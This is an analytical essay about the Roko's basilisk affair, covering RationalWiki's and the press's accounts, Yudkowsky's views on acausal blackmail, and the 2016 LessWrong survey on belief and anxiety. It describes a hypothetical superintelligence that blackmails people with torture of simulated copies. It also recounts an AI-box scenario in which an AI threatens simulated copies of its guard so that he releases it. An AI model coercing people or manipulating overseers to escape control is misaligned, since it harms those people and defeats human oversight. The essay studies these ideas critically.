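In formal logic, concluding that P is false from "P implies Q" requires the premise that Q is false. Roko's argument was practical. He thought Q would be intolerable, so he wanted people to avoid making P true, and in the comments he asked the planners of Friendly AI to replace CEV. Bensinger added that someone can believe P implies Q without taking a view on whether either is true.

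He thought the mistake mattered because it changed the accusation. Using a bad philosophical argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one. He pointed out that other members had promptly rejected Roko's reasoning.

Bensinger also complained that the tone of RationalWiki's article, and of one in the magazine Slate, might make readers think that only hobbyists discussed problems like Newcomb's paradox, which philosophers still disagree about. He compared this to attacking string theory in front of people who have never heard of it and letting them think its only followers are commenters on an amateur physics forum. RationalWiki's 2021 text still has this problem. The editors dismiss Newcomb's paradox as "rather contrived", and the academic work they cite on bargaining without communication is by a literary scholar and concerns readers and fictional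 characters.

Bensinger put only part of the blame on RationalWiki. Roko's post was dense, and some of his argument was in the comments. The ban also kept LessWrong's members from explaining what they thought, so outsiders had to reconstruct the affair from rumors and partial copies.

Bensinger was right about Roko's main conclusion, but "the opposite" slightly oversimplifies Roko's position. Roko also proposed buying a lottery ticket and giving any winnings to AI research as a way to live with the threat, and he said he was doing this. So RationalWiki's editors had some reason to connect his argument with giving, although the point of the ticket was to let donors keep nearly all their money. Bensinger found Roko's behavior hard to explain, because if the threat worked only on people who had heard of it, publishing it would create more victims. He guessed that Roko wanted an example shocking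 enough to make LessWrong's members reconsider utilitarianism.

By March 2021 the editors had rewritten the introduction to say that the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager and "suggests people should weigh possible punishment versus reward" and so accept the ideas or fund their development. They no longer imply that anybody was using the argument this way, but they still present it as a reason to donate. Further down they explain that Roko wanted partly to show a flaw in CEV, and they quote his request to replace it. A reader who stops after the introduction will probably misunderstand his purpose. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) still presents the argument as being that a benevolent AI could coerce people into building it.

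The comparison with Pascal's wager is defensible in itself. Roko made it in 2020, when he said both arguments fail for the same reason. Pascal considered one possible god and ignored others who might reward or punish different behavior.

### Whether anyone used it to raise money

Bensinger noted that nobody who repeated the fundraising claim gave an example. The 2021 article doesn't give one either, though it cites several things that might look like examples.

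One is a LessWrong comment from April 2010, three months before Roko's post. PeerInfinity, who wrote it, was a programmer giving as much as possible to the Singularity Institute. PeerInfinity had asked the Institute about splitting the money with another group, and reported that "of course they said" it would do the most good if all of it went to them. The comment shows that the Institute asked committed donors for a great deal, but it contains no threat.

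The editors also write that the Institute "used to literally claim eight lives saved per dollar donated". That overstates Salamon's 2009 estimate, which did not require the money to go to the Institute. The editors are much fairer in the supporting footnote, where they quote her, link to Muehlhauser's complaint and add her later doubts.

The last example from RationalWiki's editors is from April 2014, when MIRI asked LessWrong's members for ways an AI could take over the world. The editors say the request was for marketing. Even if it was, a story about an AI seizing power is not a threat to torture people who fail to donate.

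In September 2010 the member who later threatened to email right-wing bloggers wrote that they might stop helping the Institute over the affair, because its people now seemed like "scary-cult-like-weirdos". RationalWiki's editors quote this in a footnote too.

### What Yudkowsky believed

RationalWiki's quotation of Yudkowsky's 2010 reply stops after the lines in capitals. In the next paragraph he wrote that a Friendly AI would probably take steps to "cancel out the impact" of anyone who gave in to real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to try it. He expected the Friendly AI to protect people from blackmailers, whereas in Roko's scenario it was the blackmailer. This paragraph is the clearest evidence from 2010 that he did not accept that scenario.

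Anyone who concluded from Yudkowsky's reply that Roko's idea had alarmed him was right. He thought the idea was dangerous. He wrote that a person has to be "really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and was disheartened that people could be clever enough for that and still not keep quiet.

Yudkowsky explained the difference in 2014. He said the part about CEV had seemed so obviously wrong to him that he ignored it and thought about the whole class of similar scenarios. He did not know of any that worked, but he feared that somebody might find one, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. This account fits both halves of his 2010 reply, but including it then could have prevented a lot of trouble.

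The 2021 article is mostly accurate on this point. It quotes his statement that the chance of a Friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist is "~0", and separately reports that he did not consider open discussion of acausal trade provably safe. The anonymous editor's "Yes they really do believe that" was wrong about him, at least if "that" meant Roko's scenario.

### "Almost all of the premises"

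The editors make a more careful accusation in the 2021 introduction. They write that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the basilisk, but that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". The table compares the beliefs the editors discuss with Yudkowsky's views and shows which of those beliefs Roko's threat depends on.

| Premise | Did Yudkowsky accept it? | Does the threat need it? |
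|---|---|---|
| People will probably build a superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| It will follow CEV | He proposed CEV, but had called it obsolete | Yes, in Roko's version |
| Benefits to many people can outweigh great harm to a few | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate copy of a person is that person | Yes | Not strictly |
| Every possible quantum outcome happens | Yes | No |
| Agents can bargain without communicating | Yes, if they know enough about each other | Yes |
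| People can model the AI in enough detail | No | Yes |
| A donor who reasons well gives in to threats | No | Yes |
| A Friendly AI would carry out the punishment | No | Yes |

The editors have good evidence for what they say about weighing harm against benefit. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it would be better for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people to get dust specks in their eyes. He called torture "the obvious option", because enough tiny harms add up to more than one terrible harm. Someone who accepts that reasoning can at least imagine a well-meaning AI hurting a few donors to save millions of people.

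RationalWiki's article goes too far in saying that "LessWrong accepts" as true the kind of utilitarianism that adds up people's welfare, since its evidence is mainly Yudkowsky's essays. It also cites the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that a person with consistent preferences about risk behaves as if maximizing a numerical score. But the theorem doesn't give a way to add one person's score to another's, which utilitarians need. The article is also wrong that AI developers tend to use minimax, a method of minimizing the worst possible loss. Programmers use minimax for contests such as chess, but they train most modern systems to reduce average error.

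The editors describe Yudkowsky's view of copies fairly and trace it to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members discussed what would happen if people could duplicate minds. Their claim that the basilisk becomes "meaningless" to anybody who rejects this view isn't quite right, because an altruist might pay to stop an AI from torturing a simulated stranger, and Roko was writing for altruists. Stuart Armstrong had also described a different threat in February 2010, in which an AI tells its guard that it is simulating many copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The guard can't be sure that he isn't one of the copies, so he has a selfish reason to worry whatever he thinks about identity. The editors note that Roko did not use this argument.

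The many-worlds interpretation does not belong on the list, because the threat would be the same if there were only one world. Roko needed it only for the lottery ticket. The editors add in brackets that "modal realism is true", as if Yudkowsky believed that. Modal realism is the doctrine that every possible world exists, including worlds with different laws of physics. The many-worlds interpretation covers only outcomes that quantum mechanics allows, and the editors cite nothing by Yudkowsky to show that he believed more than that.

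An earlier version of the article wrongly said that, under timeless decision theory (TDT), punishing a copy of a person counts as punishing the person. Yudkowsky called this "either malicious or willfully ignorant", because TDT is a theory of how to choose and does not define who counts as oneself. LessWrong's members argued about his complaint in FiftyTwo's *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014). Alexander Kruel defended the wiki with quotations from LessWrong's own page on TDT and from Roko, though other members objected that he had cut Roko's words short. TobyBartels thought the sentence was an error but saw no clear sign of malice. That seems right, since Yudkowsky did accept both TDT and the view about copies, and the editors had merged them. By 2021 they had removed the sentence and put copies and TDT under separate headings.

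Yudkowsky rejected the beliefs that turn acausal bargaining into blackmail. The Alignment Forum page explains the bargaining with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. TDT recommends cooperating with the copy, since the two will make the same choice and $10 is better than $1.

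This works only if each player knows a great deal about the other. Without that knowledge, the best result for either is to be trusted and then defect. The basilisk's AI would defect by letting the donor believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out, since it would get the donation anyway and save its resources. The donor would have to understand the AI well enough to be sure it was not bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had enough knowledge to get blackmailed in this way even on purpose.

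His opinion is not a proof, and LessWrong's editors say that nobody has formally shown whether agents following theories like TDT give in to blackmail. The editors had trouble with the point themselves. According to the revision history of their page, also called *Roko's basilisk*, they once wrote that an existing AI "can't affect the probability" of its own existence, so torture would be a waste. That is causal reasoning, which TDT was supposed to replace. They later wrote more cautiously that the AI would see torture as a waste "by default".

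So "almost all" is a defensible count, but an argument fails without every one of its necessary premises. RationalWiki's own article reports that Yudkowsky thought people could not model the AI well enough, and it quotes his advice to ignore all acausal blackmail. The accusation works better as an explanation of why the idea appeared on LessWrong and frightened some of its readers. People who had never considered simulated copies or acausal trade were unlikely to invent the basilisk or be frightened by it.

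### The refutations and the copies

The advice section is the best part of the article. The editors list about a dozen conditions that must all hold before the basilisk can hurt anybody, and they rate most of them as very doubtful. Those doubts matter more than the length of the list. If there were twelve independent conditions, the chance of all of them holding would be 1 in 4,096 if each were 50 percent likely, but 28 percent if each were 90 percent likely. The editors go too far when they conclude that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. Extra details make a story less probable, but many convincing stories are true.

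A small probability would not have reassured Roko. When a commenter thought that even one in a billion was too high, he replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that many lives has an expected value of 10⁴¹ lives. The editors answer with Yudkowsky's point that an opposing AI is just as easy to imagine, so this calculation can't help anyone decide what to do.

They also repeat Yudkowsky's advice to ignore blackmail, and add an argument for people who worry that the AI might not notice their refusal. They write that if a simulation is too poor to show that a person ignores threats, it isn't really her and she need not care what happens to it. This argument is weaker than the advice itself, because an AI might simulate someone very closely and still misjudge one decision.

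The editors also remind readers that nobody has to obey a decision theory that gives terrible results. They suggest spending time with reasonable people, talking about other things, and seeing a therapist if the fear persists even when the reader knows it is irrational. LessWrong's moderators were deleting this kind of help. One member, V_V, wrote in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the basilisk, but that Yudkowsky was in no position to complain about where people learned of it after censoring it on LessWrong for years.

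RationalWiki's editors also kept a copy of Roko's post with its comments, including the objections that Yudkowsky had deleted. When LessWrong's members published their own page in 2015, they linked to that copy. A reader soon suggested another copy because it showed correctly which comments were replies to which. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, an article by the anthropologist Beth Singler about thought experiments like the basilisk as a form of religion, cites RationalWiki's screenshot of Yudkowsky's reply. The screenshot's file name gives the date as 24 June 2010, a month before Roko wrote the post, but Singler's reference has the correct month.

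## How many LessWrong readers believed or feared the argument

Most accounts of the basilisk don't separate believing the argument, fearing it, and objecting to its publication. A person can have nightmares about the basilisk without thinking it is real, or think Roko should have kept it to himself without being afraid of it. Beth Singler, for example, writes in the abstract of *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. There was plenty of uproar, but much of it was about Yudkowsky deleting the post, so it is weak evidence of how many people were anxious or thought Roko was right.

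### Reports from individuals

The earliest report of distress came from Roko, who said that the person at the Singularity Institute with nightmares wanted to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky mentioned psychological damage in his deletion notice, but he did not describe it or say how many people were affected. He may have been referring partly to the same person, or he may have heard from others in the few hours before he took the post down. Neither man mentioned the nervous breakdowns that later appeared in Wikipedia.

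In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote of the argument that, as far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He probably meant that no AI had gained a reason to blackmail anyone, since in 2010 he had himself mentioned nightmares about the argument.

LessWrong's editors write on their page *Roko's basilisk* that members broadly rejected the argument, while RationalWiki's editors describe both fear and refutation in the comments. Neither group gives numbers, so it is unclear how many of the first commenters were frightened.

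Some members thought the post was dangerous without accepting Roko's conclusion. One member who had read it later wrote that it carried two risks. The first was unlikely but would be extremely bad. The second, presumably the nightmares, was milder, but the post itself contained evidence that it had already happened. This member added that Roko had seemed to agree, after some discussion, that spreading the idea was a real danger.

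Another commenter, who sounded more frightened, would rather have an AI turn the universe into paperclips than support the Institute if supporting it meant they might be "tortured for the rest of infinity". A member replied that the Institute had no plans that would make this more likely. The commenter was not reassured and wanted somebody to supervise the Institute's work. If this was fear of the basilisk, it discouraged the commenter from supporting the Institute, although the threat in Roko's argument was supposed to encourage support.

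Roko is the best-documented case of lasting distress. In the comment where he wished he had never learned about these ideas, he also regretted finding the link that first introduced him to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to change human beings radically. He wished "very strongly" that he had never come across the means to do himself so much potential harm through a moment's carelessness.

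His estimate of "more like 1/500" shows how someone could fear the punishment without believing it would happen. He did not say exactly what the number referred to. If it was the chance of being punished, he thought there was a 99.8 percent chance that he would not be, and most people would not call that believing in the punishment. But Roko multiplied probabilities by the size of the outcome, and for someone who does that, a 1 in 500 chance of a very long torture is a terrible prospect.

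By December 2010 Roko was also defending silence about the argument. In the thread *Best career models for doing research?*, he told another member that people with the "censored knowledge" kept it to themselves because they "correctly infer" that releasing it would do more harm than good. His opinion of the argument changed later. The organizer of the 2016 survey repeated a secondhand report that Roko had come to see an upside, because people might also trade with a future AI for rewards. In 2020 Roko said publicly that the argument failed.

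RationalWiki's editors had the widest contact with frightened readers. They write in *Roko's basilisk* that some people fell into severe distress "even if intellectually they realise it's a silly idea". So at least some of the people they describe feared an argument they did not accept. The editors also cite LessWrong members who tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives, so that a future AI could not reconstruct and torture them. But people who were not upset had no reason to email the wiki for help, so even an exact count of the emails would not show how common the fear was.

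Public statements of belief are rarer than reports of distress. The closest in RationalWiki's article is from Michael Anissimov, the Institute's former advocacy director. In 2013, after he had left, he told other neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic online movement) that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously", though he did not say in that sentence that the argument was correct.

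Gwern, a longtime LessWrong member, thought that "only a few LWers" took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that people were so confident about whom it affected and how, when they knew no one it had affected and were talking to a counterexample. He was well placed to judge, but this was an impression, and the ban gave frightened members a reason not to speak up where he would see it.

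### The 2016 survey

LessWrong members had surveyed the site's readers before, but the 2016 survey was the first to include questions about the basilisk. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), it was open from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents, who took a median of about 40 minutes to complete it. Their average age was 28, and more than four in five were men. "Diaspora" refers to readers who had moved to other sites as LessWrong declined. Only 353 respondents said they were active on LessWrong, compared with 832 on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog.

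The survey had a whole section on the basilisk because, according to the user ingres, who analyzed the answers, one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Of those who answered the opening question, 1,521 (73.2 percent) knew what the basilisk was, 158 had only heard of it, and 398 had never heard of it.

Respondents also said where they had read the argument. Roko's post was the most common answer, with 323 people, closely followed by RationalWiki with 314. LessWrong's wiki had 234, word of mouth 222, Reddit 171, news articles 71 and the webcomic *xkcd* 61. Many of the 323 had probably read a copy, since the original was gone within hours.

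The main questions about belief and worry had similar sets of answers:

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): yes, but only because I worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): yes, but only because I worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |

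The 5.1 percent surprised ingres, who had expected a couple of percent at most. Eight of the 75 agreed with the argument despite having said earlier that they did not know what the basilisk was. Some others may have been joking or careless. Pollsters usually find that a few percent of people will agree to anything, and ingres regretted not asking, as a control, whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus. The survey did include a weaker check, a made-up story that only people answering dishonestly or at random would claim to have finished. Seven respondents claimed this, and only one of them was among the 75. People who tick every box as a joke therefore account for very little of the result, though someone could easily joke about the basilisk and answer everything else honestly.

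Believers could also have hidden their views by skipping the questions or lying. Only eight people skipped the first basilisk question but answered the one on depression right after the section. Ingres could not rule out that others had lied, but doubted it, mainly because none of the many LessWrong members they knew would have called the argument correct. The people Ingres knew are a poor sample of LessWrong readers, however.

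The qualified yes is harder to interpret. It could mean that Roko's reasoning is valid but people can't model an AI well enough for it to matter, which is close to Yudkowsky's view, or that the respondent accepted most of the premises but had some private reason not to worry. Either way, these 339 people said that the conclusions did not apply, so it would be misleading to add them to the 75 and report that 28 percent of readers believed in the basilisk. Their answers give some support to RationalWiki's more careful accusation, that LessWrong's ideas supply most of the premises.

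### Danger without belief

Another question was whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous. A small majority, 809 people (53.4 percent), said no. The most common reason for saying yes, given by 253 people, was that they make everybody involved look foolish. Another 194 thought they were dangerous for social reasons, for example because a cult might use them, 63 saw a danger in the decision theory itself, and 136 saw both dangers. The other 54 had different reasons.

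So 199 people, about 13 percent, thought that ideas of this kind might be hazardous in roughly the way Yudkowsky had feared. Only 36 of them had said that Roko's argument was correct. The other 163, about four in five, had not said so, and they could consistently be cautious about the subject without believing Roko's argument, since another version of it might work even if his does not.

More oddly, 39 of the 75 people who called the argument correct saw no danger in the decision theory. Perhaps they expected to be rewarded, or had not thought much about the question. The other 36, who did see a danger, are the clearest believers in the survey, and they were about 2.5 percent of the people who said whether the argument was correct.

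### How long people worried

The question about anxiety covered even a second of it, so respondents also gave the longest time they had spent worrying. Of those who answered, 714 said they had never worried, 237 chose a few seconds, 298 a minute and 176 an hour. The other 93, or 6.1 percent, chose a day or longer, including 13 who chose a month or longer, four of whom chose "years".

Only 331 people had said that they ever felt anxious, but 804 gave some length of time that they had spent worrying. Some respondents may have counted a minute spent thinking the argument through as worrying. The mismatch matters less for the longer times, because few people would describe a month of idle curiosity as worrying.

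Ingres wrote that 93.8 percent of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, a mistake that makes the community look better. That figure is the share of everyone who answered, including the 714 who had never worried. Among those who had worried, the share was 711 out of 804, or 88 percent. Ingres's conclusion that the worry was mostly brief still holds, but about one in nine of those who had worried reported a day or more.

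Respondents with autism were more likely to have felt anxious about the basilisk, and those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely. This is consistent with a 2015 comment in which a LessWrong member described the person who had been "hideously upset" as prone to anxiety and obsession, but not autistic.

Ingres also compared the answers with donations to MIRI, because critics had suggested that the organization profited from the fear. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely to have donated as others, and so were people who had ever worried about it. But the believers, who were 5 percent of the respondents, gave about $6,600, roughly 5 percent of the total. Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10, and someone trying to avoid eternal torture would probably have given more. The comparison can't show whether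 worry led to donations or whether people already concerned about AI were more likely both to worry and to donate. Ingres warned that a single false answer about money could distort the whole comparison.

### Two readings of the same numbers

RationalWiki's editors quote only the question about ever having felt anxiety. They acknowledge that the respondents were self-selected and that the result is "not statistically valid", but say it shows "non-negligible ongoing concern in the subculture, six years later". The answers they quote can't show ongoing concern, because a person who felt a moment's unease in 2011 and then forgot about it would have answered yes. The editors leave out the relevant question, about current worry, to which 29 people answered yes and another 60 answered that they worry about everything. The editors could still call those 89 people non-negligible, but that is about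 a quarter of the number who had ever felt anxious.

Ingres read the same section as evidence that anxiety about the basilisk is mostly temporary, and suspected that even some of the 89 people currently worried had just been reminded of it by the questions. That is the better reading of the typical case, but it doesn't apply to the few people who said they had worried for months or years, and RationalWiki's advice was meant for them.

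Self-selection could have raised or lowered the figures. The survey was open to anyone, and the organizers encouraged readers to share it with friends. Only 1,469 of the 3,083 respondents said whether the argument was correct, and people with strong feelings about the basilisk may have been more willing to answer. The people it hurt most had good reason to leave the community, as Roko did, and if they left, they would not have seen the survey.

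The survey's date is a bigger problem for estimating the reaction in 2010. Only 171 respondents said they had been around since before LessWrong, when Yudkowsky was writing on the blog Overcoming Bias. Many of the others must have first encountered the basilisk years later, as a famous bad idea, along with the objections to it. The ban had also ended five months before the survey opened, so LessWrong's own explanation was available. Readers in July 2010 saw a new argument and an angry reply from the site's founder, and then the discussion was deleted. A larger share of them may well have been frightened, but nobody measured how many were.

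Judging by the 2016 survey, about 2 to 5 percent of respondents believed the argument. About a fifth had felt at least a moment's anxiety about it, 6 percent reported worrying for a day or more, and fewer than 1 percent for a month or more. For 2010 there are only individual cases, including Roko, the person at the Institute and an unknown number of people who wrote to RationalWiki. This evidence is consistent with the wiki's 2021 statement that "some people" on LessWrong take the argument quite seriously, but not with the anonymous editor's original claim about the site's members in general that "they really do believe that".

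## How the story reached the press, 2012 to 2014

Between 2012 and 2014 a newspaper, several online magazines and a popular webcomic introduced the basilisk to people who had never visited LessWrong. The best evidence that a writer took the story from RationalWiki is a link or a credit. Shared wording and shared mistakes are also good evidence, since people who describe the same events independently rarely make the same error. The order of publication is weak evidence. RationalWiki's editors began writing about the basilisk soon after the ban, so all of this coverage came later, even if the journalists never looked at the wiki.

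As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the writers who relied on RationalWiki would repeat a particular mistake, and one in 50 of the others would make it on their own. Finding the mistake in an article would then make the odds that its writer relied on RationalWiki 25 times higher. Finding that the article is newer than RationalWiki's wouldn't change those odds. It also wouldn't rule out copying in the other direction, because RationalWiki's editors revised their article for years and added material from the press.

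A quotation that appears in both a press article and RationalWiki is weak evidence that the writer used the wiki, because Yudkowsky's 2010 comments survived in more than one copy. It also matters which version of the wiki the writer could have read, since the 2021 text contains corrections that were not there in 2013.

### A newspaper story and the first searches

On 25 July 2012 Nitasha Tiku published "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set" on BetaBeat, the technology site of the New York Observer. The newspaper also ran the article on its cover. The article was about the social life of LessWrong's members, and the basilisk was a small part of it. Tiku wrote about the members' open relationships, Yudkowsky's dating profile and his supposed IQ of 143. In the LessWrong thread *Article about LW Faith Hope and Singularity*, members complained that she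 had come to a private party without telling the guests she was a reporter.

LessWrong members disagreed about how badly the article portrayed them. One called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece on us by a gossip rag", and another was impressed that a writer of light features had got almost nothing wrong. Members from Toronto, London and Edinburgh said their groups were nothing like the one in the article. The person who started the thread removed the link to the article and later restored it with a "nofollow" tag, which is used to ask search engines not to count a link when ranking pages.

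In this case, the only borrowing that can be shown is the wiki's from the newspaper. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* cites Tiku as evidence that LessWrong's members still avoided speaking about the subject in 2012. Tiku had met the members herself, so she could have learned of their reluctance without the wiki. The article also describes a LessWrong thread about the news coverage in which moderators deleted the end of the discussion, starting with a comment by a user called RomeoStevens, and it links to a copy of the deleted part. Readers therefore had to go to RationalWiki to find out what LessWrong's members had said about the basilisk in response to the press.

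The phrase "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google late that year, according to RationalWiki's editors, who cite Google Trends. That service only shows how popular a search term is compared with its own peak, so a rise from almost nothing can represent very few people. Still, the timing shows that interest was already growing before the best-known blog post about the basilisk appeared in February 2013. Tiku's article came a few months before the rise, but the chart can't show whether her readers were the ones searching.

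### Charlie Stross and the February 2013 text

Charlie Stross, a British science fiction writer with a widely read blog, had mentioned the basilisk on Twitter by 22 February 2013. One of his followers replied that it was like a grown-up version of The Game, a joke contest that people lose by thinking about it. The follower had already retweeted Stross, so under that rule all his friends had lost too. RationalWiki's editors later put this reply at the top of their article.

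Stross published a post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU" the next day. He pointed out that if a superintelligence developed from a "seed AI", a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive now would have played only a very indirect part in creating it. Holding them responsible for its late arrival, he wrote, would be "like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother" for failing to foresee what her descendants would do.

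This is a good argument about blame, but Roko's AI was supposed to punish people in order to influence what they did beforehand. A donor who brings the seed AI forward by a year may also bring all its successors forward by a year, however many there are. Stross's argument does suggest that nobody in 2010 could have known which donations would have that effect, and an AI that punished people for guessing wrong would not get much useful work out of them.

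RationalWiki's editors clearly borrowed from Stross, since they added his argument to their list of refutations and linked to it. It is less clear how much he borrowed from them. Like the editors, he saw the basilisk as religion in technological form, but he could have made that comparison without the wiki's help, because he had held the same view of the whole movement for some time. In an earlier post he had traced its ideas back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. A LessWrong member who discussed that post in the thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* suspected Stross of arguing by guilt by association, and asked whether all geometers had to be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

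Two much smaller blogs provide the best evidence of what people were reading that week. On the day of Stross's post, a blogger who mostly collected academic abstracts copied part of *Roko's basilisk* under a heading that named RationalWiki. The copy shows that the article already contained the mistaken claim about timeless decision theory (TDT) that punishing a copy of a person counts as punishing the person. It also shows a mistake that the editors had removed by 2021, the claim that after Roko's post "the more sensitive on LessWrong began to have nightmares". Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, and that person had been having them before he posted.

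Two days later a blogger at Rough Beast quoted a nearly identical passage, without saying who had written it, in a post also called *Roko's Basilisk*. The passage contains the same mistake about TDT, in the same words. In the quotation the AI punishes "those who fail to help it (or help create it)", whereas the copy of 23 February has only "those who fail to help it". The words "or help create it" are still in RationalWiki's 2021 text, so the blogger had almost certainly copied a slightly newer revision of the same article, which the editors were reworking at the time.

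He also took the wiki's summary as support for his own theory that merely reading about a future superintelligence helps to bring it about, and he counted following the link that morning as one of his contributions. Few of the wiki's editors can have wanted their summary used this way. He mentioned reading LessWrong too, but he took his wording from the wiki.

### MetaFilter

RationalWiki's wording appeared again on 15 June 2014, when somebody posted about the basilisk on MetaFilter, a site where members share and discuss links. The thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opens with three sentences about LessWrong. One of them, a 34-word sentence about members who "try to work out how to erase evidence of themselves", appears unchanged in RationalWiki's 2021 article. The commenters also refer to "the wiki" and recommend its discussion page,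 so the wording clearly came from RationalWiki.

The first of the other two sentences states that people familiar with LessWrong's ideas have suffered serious distress after thinking about the basilisk. In the 2021 article, the sentence adds that this happens "even when they're fairly sure intellectually that it's a silly problem". The MetaFilter post has an ellipsis there. If the article already included this qualification in 2014, whoever made the post cut the point that people could be frightened by the basilisk without believing in it.

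According to the last sentence, Yudkowsky thinks the basilisk would not work but refuses to explain why, because he does not consider it safe to discuss acausal trade publicly. RationalWiki's editors were therefore already reporting his disbelief a month before the story reached a large magazine. The 2021 article words this differently but still reports that he refused to give his arguments.

MetaFilter's members were mostly scornful. A comment by shivohum, which had 61 favorites, said that LessWrong's members worshipped leaders, scriptures and "techno-Gods" and called it rationality. Another member, bukvich, objected in a comment with 7 favorites that this was the community at its worst, and that one might as well judge MetaFilter by its ugliest argument. One reader had always thought of LessWrong as a quiet forum for discussing cognitive biases and "could not have imagined this".

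Some commenters argued with the idea itself and quickly reached objections that LessWrong's moderators had been deleting for four years. A commenter called Fists O'Fury pointed out that a future AI might just as easily punish the people who had helped create it, or everybody. He concluded that people should act for their normal reasons, and thought anyone who changed their life over the basilisk sounded "nuts". Jonathan Livengood tried to set out the argument in steps but couldn't. The wiki did not make clear which theory of personal identity the argument needed. He also could not see why the torture scenario resembled Newcomb's paradox, and without that resemblance TDT gives the same advice as ordinary causal reasoning.

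Livengood's difficulty came partly from RationalWiki's article and partly from Roko's argument, but he had learned enough from the wiki to ask the right question. The AI would gain from punishing donors only if they could predict its behavior accurately, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the player's choice. Yudkowsky thought donors couldn't predict the AI that accurately.

### Slate

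David Auerbach, a technology columnist for the online magazine Slate, published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" on 17 July 2014. Beth Singler's references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* give a subtitle that starts "Why Are Techno-Futurists So Freaked Out". The wording implies that techno-futurists were in fact frightened.

Auerbach opened with a mock warning that the article might condemn its readers to eternal torment. He compared the basilisk to internet horror legends such as Slender Man and called it an evil, godlike AI. He admitted that what followed might sound crazy, but said that some influential and wealthy scientists and technologists believed it. He then described Roko's post, quoted Yudkowsky's furious reply, and explained timeless decision theory using Newcomb's paradox.

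It is not established that Auerbach asked anyone at LessWrong or MIRI for comment, or that he credited RationalWiki for his account. Any evidence that he relied on the wiki therefore has to come from what he wrote, and that evidence is mixed. According to Auerbach, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Yudkowsky's surviving comments don't say this. He quoted Roko's remark about one person's nightmares, warned that the post could cause more, and mentioned psychological damage to some readers in his deletion notice. RationalWiki's editors had made a similar mistake in 2013, when they turned one person's earlier nightmares into several people's reaction to the post. Auerbach may have taken the claim about several people from them, but he could also have combined the nightmares with the deletion notice himself. RationalWiki's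 2013 and 2021 texts mention nothing like a breakdown.

Other details count against the idea that Auerbach simply copied RationalWiki. He quoted more of Yudkowsky's reply than appears in RationalWiki's 2021 article, including the remark about how clever a person has to be to have a genuinely dangerous thought. He must have seen a fuller copy of the reply, though RationalWiki also hosted one.

Auerbach's evil AI is a bigger difference. Roko was writing about a Friendly AI that punished donors to save more lives, and RationalWiki's editors had explained this. The MetaFilter post from the month before warns of torture "by a Friendly Artificial Intelligence", and a commenter there cites the wiki for the idea that even a kind AI would feel obliged to punish people. If Auerbach read the same wiki article, he left out a detail it got right.

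That change hides Roko's criticism of Yudkowsky's design for a Friendly AI. Roko wanted the design replaced because an AI built to it might torture people. If the AI is simply evil, there is no design flaw to criticize, and Roko seems to be asking people to serve it. Slate's readers could easily conclude that LessWrong's members either meant to help build the AI or were too scared to talk about it.

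They would also overestimate how many people took the argument seriously. Auerbach didn't say how many people believed it, and in 2014 nobody had a figure. Few respondents to the 2016 survey called Roko's argument correct. Auerbach couldn't have known that, but he could have reported that Yudkowsky rejected the scenario, as the MetaFilter post did.

Auerbach's line about influential and wealthy believers is ambiguous, because "it" could mean the basilisk or the idea that machines will one day overtake people. He was right if he meant the latter, since plenty of rich technologists expected that and Peter Thiel had given money to the Institute. But most readers of an article about the basilisk would take "it" to mean the basilisk, and there is no evidence that Thiel or any other major donor believed in that.

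Auerbach also wrote that believing in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism'", a phrase he credited to a friend. This was more an insult than an explanation. He assumed there were enough believers to need explaining and offered no evidence that they were autistic. The closest thing to a test is again the 2016 survey, although people can feel anxious about the basilisk without believing in it. Anxiety about the basilisk was more strongly linked to anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder than to autism, so an unusual tendency to worry explains the distress better than autism does.

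Auerbach did tell readers that the basilisk could hurt only people who accepted the theories behind it, and he noted the irony that these were people who already agreed with Yudkowsky. RationalWiki's editors made much the same point when they compared it to a voodoo doll. Auerbach was also right that deleting the post had made it a legend.

Auerbach turned from Roko to Yudkowsky at the end of the article. He did not expect MIRI to build either a basilisk or a benevolent AI, but he was troubled by the combination of "messianic ambitions, being convinced of your own infallibility ...". Tiku had also made Yudkowsky sound messianic two years earlier. That doesn't show that Auerbach had read her, since critics often describe people who hope to save the world as messianic.

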